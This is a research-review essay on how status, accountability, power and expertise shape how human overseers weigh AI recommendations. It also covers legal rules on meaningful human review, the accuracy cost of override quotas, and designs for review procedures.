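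An AI's overseer usually knows roughly what her audience wants. A hospital that has just paid for an AI probably wants radiologists to use it, and a compliance officer worried about rubber-stamping probably wants to see some overrides. Tetlock's account predicts that she will lean towards what the reader of her log wants. It also suggests a problem with making her record an answer before she sees the AI's, because she then has an earlier statement to justify. If she has to do this, she should at least know from the start that someone will ask for her reasons.

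### Decisions that outsiders will check

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla tested how having to justify a decision to outsiders affects how much weight people give advice. They asked 410 people in the United States to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value, either to decide whether to sell it or to report it on a small business loan application. A loan officer would check the estimate on the loan application. The advice came from an algorithm or a human estate agent and was always 6% below the participant's first estimate. Half the participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's valuations came within $5,000 of the sale price.

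| Average weight of advice | No accuracy rate given | 90% accuracy rate given |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, reporting on a loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, reporting on a loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |

When participants knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, they gave it more weight on the loan application than in the decision to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues think this is because an algorithm seems objective, and a loan applicant wants to avoid looking biased. In a further experiment, participants given the goal of being objective preferred the algorithm over the agent more strongly than those given the goal of being accurate did.

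Giving the accuracy rate increased reliance on the agent but not on the algorithm in the loan application. Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people under scrutiny would notice that "90%" also means wrong one time in ten, and that they forgive algorithms less. The evidence for the algorithm result is weaker. The difference between the algorithm's two rows was only marginally significant, even on a one-sided test, and participants who already gave the algorithm a weight of 0.72 had less room to increase it.

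The two settings differ in more than scrutiny. The advice was always to lower the estimate, which may be less welcome to someone hoping to sell a house for a lot than to a loan applicant worried that a high figure looks dishonest. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent's advice was just as low and received a weight of only 0.58 on the loan application when participants didn't know its accuracy. Still, no real loan officer saw participants' answers, and participants were only slightly more concerned about justifying their use of the advice on the loan application (3.82 out of 7, compared with 3.44).

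Scrutiny increased reliance on the algorithm in this study but reduced it among Almog's freelancers, probably because the two groups wanted to make different impressions. Almog's workers wanted an employer to think they were good at the task, and every switch to the AI's answer undermined that impression. A loan applicant wants to look honest rather than skilled at valuation, and an algorithm's figure is easier to defend than her own.

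### Judging the result or the method

Evaluators can judge a person by how her decisions turned out (outcome accountability) or by how she reached them (process accountability). A radiologist under outcome accountability answers for the tumours she missed, while one under process accountability answers for whether she compared the scan with earlier ones and read the patient's history.

In laboratory experiments, process accountability mostly works better than outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews evidence that process accountability makes people less likely to keep investing in failing projects and helps them judge probabilities more accurately. One proposed reason is that people who answer only for results are too anxious to think flexibly, whereas those who answer for their method know they will be safe if it is defensible.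 Another is that telling people to get the right answer doesn't show them how to find it.

Patil and colleagues raise the serious objection that experimenters in this research rarely told participants what a good process was, so participants had to think broadly to prepare for unknown questions. Organisations do tell their staff, in manuals and checklists, so process accountability may encourage people to follow even a poor checklist because doing so protects them. Experimenters also often interviewed participants under process accountability about their reasoning, which may have made them feel respected, while the other group often received only a score or a bonus.

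Accountability for results may help or hurt people who receive advice from an algorithm. Patil and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people had a simple rule for making uncertain predictions. Those who were accountable for accuracy used the rule less and looked for something better. This helps if a better method exists, but otherwise their effort to be right leads them to give good advice too little weight.

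Holding people accountable for both process and outcomes may work better than holding them accountable for either alone. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports that forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for process, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for outcomes. Unlike forecasters, however, many overseers don't learn how their decisions turned out.

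Even when outcomes are known, managers can learn little from them about a reviewer until she has seen a lot of cases. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time makes about five mistakes in 100 cases. If there are exactly five, a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes on average will catch two or fewer almost a third of the time, while one who catches only 30% will catch three or more about one time in six. Managers who can't wait for a longer record have to look at the reviewer's process, and software records whether she agreed with the AI more reliably than any other part of that process.

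### What the law requires of human review

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 14 does not set a minimum number of overrides.

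It also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which include many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

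Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are "based solely on automated processing". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that an employer or lender can't avoid this rule by having someone click "approve", because European regulators' 2017 guidelines say that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". In 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender using it "draws strongly" on it. This is about as close as EU law comes to a test of how much weight a person gives an algorithm, but the court set no numerical threshold.

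The Dutch data-protection authority enforced Article 22 in 2026 by fining Uber nearly €825 million for suspending drivers' accounts automatically. *Automated decisions*, by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case, reports a complete absence of human intervention, so there was no human review to assess. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 goes further. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, by PPC Land, reports that the guidance requires human assessors to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when warranted, which does not oblige them to override sound recommendations.

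In the United Kingdom, a new version of the rule has been in force since 5 February 2026. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It says a person should review the decision before it takes effect, understand how the system works, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. This has to happen for every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough, and the organisation should keep a record of what the person did. The guidance is still a draft, and in November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

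Of the sources here, a 2019 ICO blog post comes closest to using override rates as evidence. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. Routine agreement is thus a warning sign, but reviewers can address it by showing how they assessed the outputs. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the AI, though it didn't offer the same protection to those who agree with it for good reasons.

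The ICO's audit checklist, *Human review*, tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it, but sets no target for overrides. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers plant misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. This measures whether the reviewer notices mistakes, which an override rate can't do.

When the ICO looked at how employers used automated recruitment tools, it considered which applications got a proper review. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who reads the applications the tool marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A manager who also rejected a few green candidates would have a respectable override rate while still rejecting every red one without a proper review.

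None of these regulators demands an override quota, but a cautious employer might introduce one anyway, because overrides are easy to count and show to an inspector, while careful agreement leaves no obvious evidence. Staff may also adopt their own informal quota if they hear that auditors are suspicious of people who always agree.

### What an override quota does to accuracy

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer overrides 50 of them. She is right 30 times and wrong 20 times, so 20 of the AI's mistakes remain and she has added 20 of her own. That leaves 40 errors, ten fewer than without a review.

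Her employer now requires 100 overrides. She has already rejected everything she had doubts about, so she picks another 50 at random from the remaining 950. Only 20 of those 950 are wrong, and she can expect to hit about one of them. The other 49 overrides turn right answers into wrong ones. The total rises to

40 + 49 − 1 = 88

which is far worse than having no reviewer at all.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors left |
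|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Finds every mistake | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The reviewer in the example | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Picks 50 at random | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| The reviewer in the example, quota of 100 | 100 | 31 | 69 | 88 |
| Finds every mistake, quota of 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Three of these reviewers have the same 5% override rate but leave 0, 40 and 95 errors. Override rates did not identify the most accurate judges in Angelova and colleagues' study either.

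The last row shows that even a perfect reviewer would leave 50 errors under the quota. There are only 50 mistakes to find, so half of her 100 overrides have to be wrong. She corrects 50 mistakes and introduces 50 new ones, leaving as many errors as there were before her review.

An extra override reduces the number of errors only if the AI's recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. The cut-off is lower when accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a correct one. If it did ten times as much harm, an override would be worth making whenever the chance of a mistake was above one in 11, or about 9%. But the recommendations the reviewer picks at random have only a 2% chance of being wrong, so the quota would still do harm.

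A sensible reviewer might meet the quota in cases where a wrong answer matters least. This limits the damage but makes the log useless as a guide to the AI's accuracy. Unless she identified the overrides she made only to meet the quota, retraining the system on her overrides would teach it 49 new mistakes.

An override rate of zero can still be informative. If the AI is known to be wrong in about 50 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who normally catches 60% of mistakes has practically no chance of missing them all, so one who never overrides is almost certainly not checking or unable to spot the mistakes. If the AI is wrong only once in 10,000 cases, the same record would be normal. The ICO's suspicion of routine agreement therefore makes sense only alongside an estimate of the AI's error rate. A reviewer who knows that zero looks bad can also avoid it with a single override, after which the rate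 reveals very little.

### Reviewing code and approving agents' actions

Programmers increasingly review code written by AI, and many also supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves and may ask permission before deleting a file or sending an email. Status concern probably matters more in code review. A team can see who commented on a piece of code and who approved it, so an engineer who approves a long change without a comment may look as though she hasn't read it. The easiest way for her to avoid that impression is to comment on something minor, such as a variable's name. Usually only one person sees an agent's permission requests, so someone who approves 50 in a row is more likely to be tired or bored than worried about appearances. Status concern could matter more there if a company reads the approval log after an accident.

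The evidence doesn't yet separate these motives. Butler and colleagues' experiment at Microsoft tested how engineers judge the people who write code. The researchers did not vary who would see the reviews or how much code each engineer had to read, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers find fault to look careful or approve too easily because they are busy.

Studies of real workplaces have the opposite problem, because several pressures act at once. The ICO's hiring managers skipped low-scoring candidates when they had many applications, which suggests workload played a part, but nobody varied the number of applications. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' own privacy regulator, which says that fear of consequences can discourage people from overriding.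 The report's example is Poland's employment service, where advisers were formally able to change an algorithm's classification of job seekers between 2014 and 2019, but often couldn't do so effectively because of heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation, any one of which might have been enough.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have separated the effects of status and workload in code review or agent supervision. An experimenter could do this by giving engineers either ten or 40 AI-written changes to review in a day, planting known faults in some of them, and telling a random half of each group that their team leader will see their record. If engineers with 40 changes miss more faults whether or not their team leader is watching, workload is the cause. If engineers who are being watched reject more sound code but catch no more of the planted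 faults, they are trying to look diligent without reviewing any better. They might instead catch more faults, as the students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment did. The results for watched engineers with 40 changes would be the most interesting, because this group has a strong reason to look careful but little time to review each change.

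## Rank, power and expertise of the overseer

A junior radiologist may override an AI to impress her manager. The head of her department may override it because years in charge have made him sure of his own readings, and he would do so even if nobody saw the log. Both wanting standing and already having it can make a person give advice less weight, so a record of overrides isn't enough to tell which was the cause. Seniority also tends to bring power over other people's pay and prospects, respect from colleagues, and knowledge of the work, but only the knowledge is a good reason to give advice less weight.

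### Power and confidence

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment that separated power from knowledge by making randomly chosen people feel powerful. In it, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. Afterwards they saw another person's estimates and could revise their own.

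| What people wrote about | Confidence in first guesses (1 to 7) | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Having power | 4.32 | 0.19 |
| Recent meals | 3.96 | 0.26 |
| Lacking power | 3.90 | 0.28 |

People who wrote about having power were no more accurate to begin with, so their extra confidence had no basis. The advice was the correct answer rounded to the nearest dollar, and all three groups gave it far too little weight.

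In the next experiment, the advice was other students' real estimates of university fees. The weight of advice was 0.19 among students who had written about having power and 0.25 among those who had written about lacking it. The first group's final answers were off by $10,015 on average and the second group's by $8,748, a difference that could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that power led students to underuse good advice. Averaging their own estimates with the advice would have reduced the first group's error by $1,542 and the second group's by $498.

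Image concern is an unlikely explanation, because these participants had no manager or colleague to impress, and the powerful ones were already more confident before they saw any advice. It may matter more at work, where people in senior roles may feel they ought to look sure of themselves. See and colleagues raise this possibility in discussing their survey of 208 people about to start business school. Those who reported more power took slightly less advice, according to their coworkers. If they were trying to look like leaders, it probably didn't work, because coworkers rated people who took more advice as better leaders. However, coworkers who like someone may give them high ratings for everything.

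### Why powerful people ignored experts

An adviser's expertise should make advice harder to ignore, but it may also make the adviser a rival. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) used a similar writing task with 199 students, who guessed strangers' weights from photographs. Each student then saw estimates from an adviser who had scored either about average or in the top 5% in an earlier session. The table shows how often students ignored the advice completely.

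| What students wrote about | Average adviser | Top 5% adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Having power | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| Lacking power | 31.0% | 6.7% |

Tost and colleagues argue that powerful people see an expert's advice as a challenge to their position and become more confident in response. Among students with a top adviser, those who had written about having power rated their own competitiveness at 5.70 out of 7, while those who had written about lacking it gave 4.32. The two groups gave similar ratings when the adviser was average. But students gave these ratings after their final estimates, so ignoring the expert may have made them feel competitive, instead of the other way round.

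A further experiment avoided this problem by varying competition directly. All 202 participants wrote about having power and then learned that they would later either compete or cooperate with their adviser. Those expecting to compete ignored a top adviser on 38.7% of judgements, compared with 15.1% for those expecting to cooperate. Rivalry with an adviser is a different motive from the wish to impress an observer, which Levy's and Weitzner's models describe.

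The size of these effects is doubtful. In another experiment by Tost and colleagues, also with jars of coins, the weight of advice was 0.14 in the powerful group and 0.63 in the other group. That difference is more than five times the one See and colleagues found with a similar task. Harvard University has also found that Tost's co-author Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, so independent replication is especially important. See and colleagues' results are a safer guide to how much power matters. Neither team used advice from an AI, and briefly remembering having power may not have the same effect as holding it for years.

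### Forecasters who discounted an algorithm

Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups guessed a stranger's weight and estimated the chances that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Everyone then received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others from people.

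The lay people gave the algorithm more weight. The professionals gave very little weight to either source, less than the 0.3 typical of such experiments. The lay people's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice apparently came from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it apparently came from people.

This is an early result, and three events are too few to show who forecasts better. The advice on one event was also poor, giving a 12% chance of sanctions shortly before a government imposed them. The professionals were older than the lay people and almost all men, so the groups differed in more than expertise. The professionals don't seem to have particularly disliked algorithms, because they discounted people's advice too. Logg and colleagues mention an earlier study in which experienced attorneys gave less weight than law students did to advice on likely verdicts.

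The professionals may have had relevant knowledge that the advice didn't reflect, or they may have been overconfident. They may also have disliked deferring on questions it was their job to answer. If they had useful knowledge, they should often have been right when they rejected advice. Studies from 2025 and 2026 make it possible to test this with AI.

### Whether experts reject the right recommendations

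The most informative comparison of doctors by rank comes from a hospital in South Korea. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents to diagnose 100 images of the ear. Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same images again with an AI's answers in front of them.

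The AI was right on 95 of the images. This figure and the published counts give a rough estimate of how each group would have done if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever it contradicted their first diagnosis.

| When the first diagnosis differed from the AI's | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 66% | 84% | 80% |
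| Right after rejecting it | 42% | 47% | 17% |
| Right overall | 78% | 89% | 79% |
| Right if they had always accepted | 80–83% | 87–90% | 89–93% |

The professors accepted the AI's answer least often, but accepting it every time would have given them at most four more right answers in 76 cases. They evidently had some sense of which recommendations to doubt. The junior residents mostly lacked this sense, and their rejections lost them at least 24 right answers in 236 cases.

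Even so, the senior residents ended up more accurate than the professors across all 100 images (93.8% against 89.7%). Of the professors' 31 remaining mistakes, 14 were on images where their first diagnosis had matched the AI's. Yi and colleagues attribute changes away from a matching diagnosis to ordinary inconsistency between readings three months apart. There were only three professors, so one person's habits could explain much of the pattern.

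In other studies, experts had less reason for their caution. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Without AI, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the tutors' training gave them no visible advantage. When participants saw answers from GPT-4, an older language model, but no explanation, the tutors were wrong on 20.6% of the cases it got right, compared with 13.4% for the lay people. The tutors also followed fewer of its mistakes, 66.0% compared with 75.5%. But because the AI was right four times in five, the tutors' scepticism caused more errors than it prevented. The tutors were 22 years old on average, so the study shows the effect of training rather than seniority.

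In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists, who had an average of 15 years' experience, to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI's answer. The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer 10% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and 14% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Special knowledge can't explain this, because doctors who could tell good recommendations from bad ones would have switched more often when the AI was right. The AI was right in 71% of these disagreements, so the dermatologists would have done much better by always accepting its answer. More experienced dermatologists relied on it slightly less.

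Seniority helps more clearly when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many such studies, also reports that experts are less likely to follow incorrect advice.

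Experienced doctors benefited from good AI advice at least as much as students did in a study by Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. The study tested 259 Swedish doctors and medical students on images of children's eardrums. A researcher had written the supposed AI's answers, which were correct for 18 of the 21 images. On those 18, accuracy rose from 71% to 87% among doctors with at least 11 years' experience, and from 69% to 83% among students. On the other three, it fell from 56% to 36% among the experienced doctors, and from 35% to 17% among students.

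These participants took a researcher's quiz anonymously, which is not much like being corrected by an AI in front of a junior colleague. None of the studies varied who would see the answers, so they can't show whether senior people are more or less concerned than junior people about how relying on AI looks to others.

### Whether AI threatens standing more than a person does

Some professionals take comparison with an AI as an insult. Monash University's *Revealed* describes research led by Gerri Spassova in which people imagined working for a travel agency. A client had taken an hour of their time and then booked the trip elsewhere, with either another human agent or an AI. When the client came back to book a new trip, participants were less willing to spend time with one who had used the AI than with one who had used another human agent. Spassova says advisers think AI is much worse than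 they are, so a client who treats the two as alternatives seems disrespectful. Financial advisers often felt offended too.

Working under an algorithm can also lower a person's status. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people attributed lower status to workers managed by an algorithm than to workers managed by a person. Participants assumed that an algorithm can manage only simple tasks, so the worker's job must be simple.

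Neither study measures how much weight an overseer gives advice. Spassova's participants reacted to a client's choice, and the workers in Jago and colleagues' research had an algorithm as their boss, whereas an overseer has the final say. The closest parallel is probably an overseer who has to justify every override but can accept recommendations without comment. Her colleagues might conclude that the AI is really in charge, and she might override it to show that it isn't. But any resentment she feels may not change her decisions.

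An AI's advice could even be less threatening than a person's, because an AI can't gossip or enjoy being right. A senior doctor who accepts a correction from a junior colleague may worry that she will tell others or eventually take his job. But an employer can copy an AI across a whole department, so accepting its corrections might seem to prove that the department needs fewer doctors. Which worry matters more probably depends on how secure the doctor's job is.

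Experts may also be reluctant to admit that an AI influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment decisions, people with more investment expertise reported 0.47 standard deviations less influence from the AI. The differences in how far they actually moved towards its advice were smaller, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and could have been due to chance. These experts may have understated the AI's influence to protect their image, or they may not have noticed it.

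### Separating overconfidence from threatened standing

Experts who reject good recommendations without special knowledge to justify doing so may be overconfident, or they may feel that their standing is threatened. Asking them how confident they are doesn't show which explanation is right. In See and colleagues' experiments, people were overconfident before any adviser appeared, but Tost and colleagues argue that a threatening adviser can make people more confident. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to measure confidence before participants knew whose advice they would get, and again afterwards.

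Researchers can better test whether experts discount AI recommendations because of overconfidence or a threat to their standing by changing one cause at a time and seeing whether experts give the same recommendations more weight. Accurate feedback on experts' past decisions should correct overconfidence, and presenting the AI as a partner instead of a competitor should reduce the threat to their standing.

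| Reason for rejecting the AI | Were the rejections sound? | Effect of accurate feedback | Effect of presenting the AI as a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful private knowledge | Mostly | Little change | Little change |
| Overconfidence | Often not | More weight on the AI | Little change |
| Threatened standing | Often not | Little change, or less weight | More weight on the AI |

If overseers discount AI advice out of concern for their standing, feedback might lead them to give it even less weight, because learning that an AI outperforms them could make the AI more threatening. Feedback may also fail to fully correct overconfidence, since people in Zonca and colleagues' dot experiment knew their own accuracy and still discounted advice.

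These experts might also be protecting their image. The experimenter could test this by telling half of them that junior colleagues would see their record. If professors in that half reject more recommendations than those in the other half, they still want to look skilled despite their rank.

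## Designing review roles and incentives

An employer can do little about how much an overseer cares what people think of her, but it has more control over what her manager sees, when she gets the AI's answer and what earns her a good review. Changing any of these can reduce one distortion and make another worse. Researchers have tried few such changes on people overseeing an AI, so much of the case for these changes rests on economic models, simulations and experiments designed to answer other questions.

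### Hiding reliance from whoever decides pay

An organization could show the manager who decides an overseer's pay and promotion only how accurate her final decisions were, and send the log of her switches and overrides to auditors. This is meant to reduce overriding to look skilled, and it has better evidence behind it than the other options. The Upwork experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* was nearly a direct test. The software recorded every switch in all three groups, and workers could tell this from the order of the screens. Those who knew the HR specialist wouldn't see the record were 2.7 percentage points more accurate.

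Overseers may also care how they look to auditors, though. In Almog's second experiment, people relied less on AI when they expected a stranger to review their use of it on a video call, although the review had no consequences. An audit that ends in a conversation about one person's override rate could have the same effect. Auditors could work with codes instead of names, and identify an overseer only after finding a run of bad decisions. This might not reassure overseers, just as telling the specialist about workers' good records didn't restore reliance on AI in the Upwork experiment. Some people may also avoid a tool because it leaves a record. *Barriers to AI Adoption* cites research by Houeix on taxis in Senegal, where digital payments spread more slowly because they made data visible.

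The main drawback of hiding reviewers' reliance on the AI is that it also hides careless approval. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a radiologist who approves everything unread will also be 95% accurate. That looks excellent to a manager who sees only results, and a careful colleague can't score much higher. Somebody has to read the log or test the radiologists in another way.

### Why results are safer to show than actions

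*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) gives a more general reason to show how people's decisions turned out but hide what they decided. In its model, an expert wants her employer to think she is able. The employer sees whether her decision was right and may also see what she decided. Seeing whether it was right helps the employer, but seeing what she decided can lead her to ignore what she knows.

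His numerical example works well with X-rays. Half of the scans show a fracture. An able radiologist recognises every fracture but does no better than a coin toss on clear scans, and a less able one is guessing on every scan. Half of radiologists are able, and none of them knows which kind she is. If the employer sees only whether each reading was right, a radiologist does best by reporting what she sees, and she is right 62.5% of the time. A right reading raises the employer's estimate of the chance that she is able from 50% to 60%, and a wrong one lowers it to 33%. (Prat gives 40% for the last figure, but his own probabilities imply a third.)

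Now let the employer see the readings as well. If radiologists went on reporting honestly, the employer would put the chance that one is able at:

| Her reading | The scan shows a fracture | The scan is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 67% | 50% |
| Clear | 0% | 50% |

Reporting a fracture never makes a radiologist look worse to the employer than reporting a clear scan, and it sometimes makes them look much better. Radiologists who see a clear scan therefore have a reason to report a fracture anyway, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. In the best remaining equilibrium, all radiologists give the same answer on every scan. They are right half the time, and the employer learns nothing about which of them are skilled.

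In Prat's model, experts don't know how able they are, so they do what an able person would be expected to do. When the choice is whether to follow or override a good AI, that may mean following it. In Weitzner's model, workers know how able they are and override the AI too much. An employer who judges people on results alone removes both incentives. This is a strong argument for hiding from employers whether workers followed the AI, because few employers know which of the two problems they have.

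Showing an expert's actions to the employer is sometimes better than hiding them. Prat finds that if neither action is much better evidence of ability than the other, experts stay honest when the employer can see what they do, and the employer learns more about them. Showing actions is also safer when the results are likely to come out, because fear of being wrong stops an expert from choosing the impressive answer. He concludes that employers shouldn't reveal an action before its consequences, and cites a report that all of the 30 or so countries with open-government codes allowed some secrecy while a decision was in progress. Similarly, a hospital could release a radiologist's overrides to her manager only after it has confirmed the patients' diagnoses. This may have a limited effect, since the Upwork workers held back from relying on the AI even though the specialist would see their accuracy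 next to their reliance.

Showing results can also do harm when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden) shows that a career-minded expert whose results are visible may become more likely to choose the answer that is probably true over the one that is best for her employer. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance of a brain bleed. If missing a bleed does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, she should report a possible bleed. But she is more likely to be right if she reports no bleed, so a manager who only counts right and wrong answers gives her a reason to do that instead.

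### Whether a manager can promise not to look

Weitzner discusses a more drastic version in which only the worker sees the algorithm's recommendation, so overriding it can't impress the manager. In the earlier example, where low-skill workers are 55% accurate, the algorithm 75% and high-skill workers 90%, this would raise forecast accuracy from 77% to 82.5%, the best possible.

A manager who promises not to look at the override log would learn a great deal by breaking that promise. If workers believed her, only high-skill workers would ever override, so a single override in the log would prove that a worker was high-skill. Without the log, a correct forecast raises her estimate of the chance that a worker is high-skill only from 50% to 55%. Weitzner expects firms to be tempted, and Prat finds the same conflict in his model, in which the employer gains most from looking afterwards in the situations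 where it most needed to promise not to. Software that denies managers access to the log would be more convincing than a policy. Even a promise that everyone believes leaves the firm knowing less about whom to promote.

A manager could also withhold the algorithm's recommendation until the worker has given a final forecast. In Weitzner's model, this is worse than doing nothing. The workers in the example are 72.5% accurate on average when they work alone. The manager would have two answers for each case but no way of knowing which workers are skilled, so she could do no better than the 75% accuracy she would get by always using the algorithm's answer.

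Firms could also leave the log open and remove the career concern. If a long-term contract fixed a worker's pay regardless of what he did, he would gain nothing by seeming skilled and would be willing to use the algorithm efficiently. Weitzner doubts that many firms would offer such a contract, because it might attract mainly low-skill applicants and a high-skill worker could leave for a better offer. A worker on fixed pay also gains nothing by being right, so the firm might have to give him some company shares as well. Fixed pay also wouldn't reduce embarrassment, which seems to have been enough to change decisions in Almog's video-call experiment.

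### A second person to settle disagreements

Withholding the recommendation fails in that example because nobody is left to settle disagreements between the worker and the algorithm. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that adds a second person for this. The first person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, the second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. Since neither person receives a recommendation, neither can look weak by accepting one or avoid blame by following one, and neither has to retract a first answer.

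Suppose the question has two possible answers, each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. The procedure then has an accuracy of

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second term covers cases where the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person sides with the first person. The third term covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI.

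An overseer who gets the AI's advice after forming her own view has an accuracy of

ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aH

where H is the share of helpful corrections she accepts, and F is the share of harmful ones. Take a human accuracy of 0.7 and an AI accuracy of 0.8, and let her accept half of the helpful corrections and 30% of the harmful ones.

| | Both right | Person right, AI wrong | Person wrong, AI right | Total accuracy |
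|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers, second person decides | 0.560 | 0.098 | 0.168 | 0.826 |
| Overseer with advice | 0.560 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.778 |

The advised overseer does worse than the AI alone, which would score 0.8. She falls short of the independent procedure only because of cases where she is wrong and the AI is right. A fresh person sides with the AI in 70% of those cases, while she accepts the AI's correction in only half. If she accepted 70%, she would do as well as the two people together, for less money. The person and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, so over 1,000 cases the independent procedure would require 380 extra readings to get 48 more right than she does.

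The procedure also stops being worthwhile once the AI is good enough. The two people overrule the AI only when both disagree with it, so including them helps only if two people who agree with each other are right more often than the AI is. That requires

a < h² / [h² + (1 − h)²]

which is about 0.845 when h is 0.7. With an AI at 0.95, the procedure would be right only 88.9% of the time. People who are right 90% of the time could still improve on an AI with an accuracy of up to about 0.988.

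Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by pairing people who had answered the same questions without AI. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten of their datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 on average). The procedure needed a second person in 22% of cases for classifying book reviews and in 49% for spotting fake hotel reviews. It was also more accurate than 11 of 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations, and less accurate than three. Those three all involved the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

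The formula overestimates the gains, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. In the datasets, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. With these rates, accuracy in the worked example falls from 0.826 to about 0.80, no better than the AI alone. An advised overseer who behaved like the people in the datasets, accepting 34% of helpful corrections and 20% of harmful ones, would score about 0.75.

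An organisation that employs overseers mainly to catch the AI's mistakes should worry about that 47%. When the AI was wrong, the independent procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who received the AI's advice. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the procedure was about ten points more accurate.

The procedure's results depend heavily on the second person, who settles the disagreements. When that person was a strong performer, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points if the first person was weak and by 5.6 points if the first person was strong. When the second person was weak, the procedure did one to three points worse than AI advice. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving senior staff for the disputed cases. This might also suit senior staff who dislike being corrected, since the procedure never requires them to accept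 a correction.

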